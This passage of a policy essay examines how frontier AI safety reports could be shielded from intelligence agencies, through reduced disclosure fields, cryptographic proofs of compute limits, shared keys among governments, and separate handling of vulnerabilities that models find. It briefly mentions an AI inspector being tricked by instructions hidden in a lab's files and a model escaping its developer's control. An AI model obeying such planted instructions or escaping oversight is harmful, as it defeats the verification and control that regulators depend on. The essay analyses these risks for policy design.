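Other proposals rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) would have companies tell the FTC and consumers about a model's training data, training methods and capabilities. In September, a group of senators also chose the FTC to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The FTC does not spy on foreign labs, but it can take companies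 to court, so companies may be as wary of it as pilots were of the aviation regulator. A firewall is also pointless for information that companies must give consumers, since foreign analysts can read it too.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes putting assessors from federally funded research centres between the developers and the NSA. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, already have secure buildings and technical staff. The assessors could catch the NSA's errors but would add time and expense to each test, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

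These centres do not depend on AI companies for money, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better at correcting a mistaken test than at withholding information from the NSA. To keep that information from the agency, Congress would have to let the centres report only a conclusion and keep the lab's submissions to themselves.

Private auditors could hold the details instead. Under the draft bill, they would see a large developer's unredacted records and send CAISI a report at least twice a year. The market for such auditors barely exists, so ARI wants the government to conduct all examinations at first. An auditor also cannot refuse every official demand, since the Defense Production Act applies to auditors as well as labs.

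The government has not yet made the arrangements a civilian custodian would need. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined OpenAI's plan to make CAISI the main federal evaluator. Khan suggested that companies file an unredacted copy of each public safety report with a regulator so that it could check what they had left out. But the security clearances and data-sharing agreements needed to combine classified intelligence with model tests did not exist in usable form. The draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

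Even a strong custodian can fail to keep the reports from intelligence agencies if its superiors order it to share them, as the White House could order CAISI to do. An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be harder to pressure, but Congress could change its powers.

### Reports with fewer fields

An intelligence agency cannot get information from a custodian who never received it. The table lists seven fields common in other rules and proposals, plus one from ARI's blueprint. For each field, it shows what a safety official could manage with and what an intelligence analyst would lose if the report included only that.

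| Field | Shorter version for a safety official | What an analyst would lose | Is the shorter version enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and owner | The lab's name and one contact | Personal details of staff and owners | Yes, unless the owner may be under sanctions |
| Training compute | A range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 | The exact total | Usually |
| Start and end dates | The week when the model will be ready for tests | The length of the run | Yes |
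| Location | An address in a sealed file for emergencies | A site to watch or break into | Usually |
| Security measures | A pass or fail from an auditor | A list of weak points | Yes, if the auditor is competent |
| Test results | Which danger levels the model reached | Exact scores and working attacks | Only in part |
| Control of the weights | One person who can withdraw the model at any hour | The names of everyone with access | Yes |
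| Automation of research | Whether people still check enough of the AI's work | How the lab divides its computing power | Only in part |

Governments could make most of these changes just by rewriting a form. They could also ask for fewer reports. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers report only customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. The lab in Lyon might then stay out of American files, but the government would also miss a dangerous customer that did not fit the profile.

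Reporting ranges instead of exact totals would deprive safety officials of some early warnings. A lab might train a leading model with 2×10^25 operations when its competitors need 9×10^25. Both totals fall in the same range, so the report would hide a large gain in efficiency. Officials would have to notice it from test results, after the model existed.

Removing a field protects little if a reader can calculate it from the others. The technical documentation that the AI Act requires does not ask for the number of chips or their utilisation, but a reader can estimate both. The lab in Lyon would record 1.2×10^26 operations, 174 days of training and about 104 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Dividing the energy by the time gives a power draw of 25 megawatts, roughly that of 20,000 H100 chips. Combined with the total operations and the duration, that chip count gives a utilisation of 40% if the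 chips peak at 10^15 operations a second. To prevent this, the lab would have to give officials at least one of the three recorded figures only as a wide range, and outside information could still narrow that range.

A law would also have to list the questions officials may ask and make them justify each addition. Otherwise, they could keep adding questions, as the 2024 American proposal would have let them do.

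### Proving a limit without showing the figures

Two rivals may need to know only that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. A lab can already use cryptography to prove that a hidden number is below a limit. It first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the number without revealing it. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that the number is below the limit without learning anything else about it. It is harder to show that the hidden number is the run's true total, because a lab could commit to a false one.

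In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to check such a claim against what the chips did. Meters in a data centre could recognise training by its pattern of power use and report only the type of work. It is unclear whether this would work if an operator disguised the pattern or tampered with the meter.

An inspector could also repeat a small random sample of the work inside a machine that both sides trust. Suppose a data centre records 100,000 equal jobs as customer service, but 1,000 of them were secretly training. If the inspector repeats 300 jobs, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

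1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The check repeats only 0.3% of the jobs. If only 100 jobs were false, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be about 26%, so catching a small violation would require a much larger sample.

Special circuits inside the chips could sign a record of the code they run. Some Nvidia chips already have a limited version in their "confidential computing" feature, but Fist and colleagues think it needs to be much more robust. They also describe an AI inspector that would examine a lab's secret files, report only whether the lab had kept the agreement, and then erase its memory. The lab might trick the inspector with instructions hidden in the files.

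A full zero-knowledge proof of an AI calculation would reveal the least, but producing one still takes far too much computing. One series of prize contests made related cryptography 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category, but such gains may not be enough. If, for illustration, a proof took 10,000 times as much computing as the training run itself, an 11-fold improvement would still leave it needing about 900 times as much.

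None of these methods is mature. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work in the field. They recommend contests in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, a pilot data centre, and test clusters that might cost tens of millions of dollars. Under their plan, American intelligence agencies would help look for weaknesses. Their help would make the methods stronger, but a Chinese lab might suspect the agencies of hiding some weaknesses for their own use.

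Even a perfect proof can reveal too much if the inspector can choose the questions. If a run's total computation could be anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, the inspector could find it to within about 0.7% by asking ten times whether it is above or below a chosen number, narrowing the range each time. An agreement would therefore have to fix the question in advance and allow only one answer per run.

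For a safety official, the main drawback is that the proof covers only what the agreement limits, so it would not reveal that a small model had learned to make a biological weapon. It also covers only declared data centres, so Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to search for undeclared ones using satellites, intercepted communications and chip sales records. Governments would therefore have to spy more elsewhere, even though labs could give inspectors fewer secrets.

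### Joint oversight with foreign partners

Several governments could hold a report that none of them could read alone. The lab would encrypt the report and divide the key among them using a technique called secret sharing. In a simplified version, the key is 7, and the lab draws the line *y* = 3*x* + 7. It gives the European Commission the point (1, 10), CAISI the point (2, 13) and Britain's AI Security Institute the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. Countless lines pass through a single point, so one point does not reveal the key. Real systems use the same method with much larger numbers.

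If the NSA obtained CAISI's share, it would still need another custodian's help to open the report. The custodians could agree in advance to open reports only for safety tests. Sastry and colleagues list a stricter version, in which a risky training run could not start unless several parties approved it.

The encryption is ready, but governments have not yet agreed to the arrangement. Safety officials would have to wait for a foreign partner before they could read a report, and the delay could be dangerous if a model had already escaped its developer's control. They would also have to trust the partner's own barriers against intelligence use. Because American and British intelligence agencies work closely together, the lab in Lyon would probably insist that the European Commission take part whenever a report is opened.

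Article 78 already lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement ensures adequate protection. The American draft bill would have CAISI coordinate with allies on test environments. However, Conner noted that the secret American testing framework may not allow companies to share covered models with foreign governments.

Once two custodians open a report, either can copy it, which ends their joint control. A custodian that benefits from the intelligence may also agree to open too many reports, a risk that critics saw in Europol's role in the bank-transfer agreement. The lab still holds the original figures, which its own government can demand and foreign spies can try to steal.

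### A dangerous cyber capability

Shortening reports doesn't help when the safety official and the intelligence analyst need the same fact, such as that a model broke into seven of ten practice networks. Suppose the model also found 40 unknown flaws in a common make of router. The official would need to know about the flaws to warn the right companies, but a hacking team could use the same information immediately.

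Reporting the model's score separately from the flaws it finds would solve part of the problem. An independent assessor could send each flaw directly to the router's maker and tell the custodian only that the model had crossed the danger level. The intelligence agency would then learn the details when the maker released a patch, at the same time as everyone else. If repairs took nine days, the agency would lose a nine-day head start.

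Executive Order 14409 already provides for a clearinghouse under the Treasury in which officials and companies are to find flaws and distribute patches, according to Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026). Such a body could send reports first to the makers of the flawed software. But if NSA staff run the test, they see the flaws before anyone sends a report, so changing who receives it first would not keep the flaws from the agency. Lending NSA experts to an outside assessor would help only if a law barred them from taking the details back to the agency, and outsiders could hardly check whether they obeyed it.

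The conclusion alone would still be useful to a spy. Officials also cannot keep it vague for long, because a hospital needs to know whether the danger concerns its routers or its email. Such details help defenders, but they also narrow an attacker's search.

A weakness in encryption is even harder to keep from intelligence use, because no maker can repair it within days. Fist and colleagues give the example that governments might act when an AI system finds an efficient way to break a major cipher such as RSA or AES. Outside cryptographers, rather than the NSA, could check the discovery, but the agency would still need to know which cipher to replace on military networks. Once it knew, only a rule against using the discovery, and the agency's willingness to obey it, would stop it from reading foreign messages that the cipher still protected.
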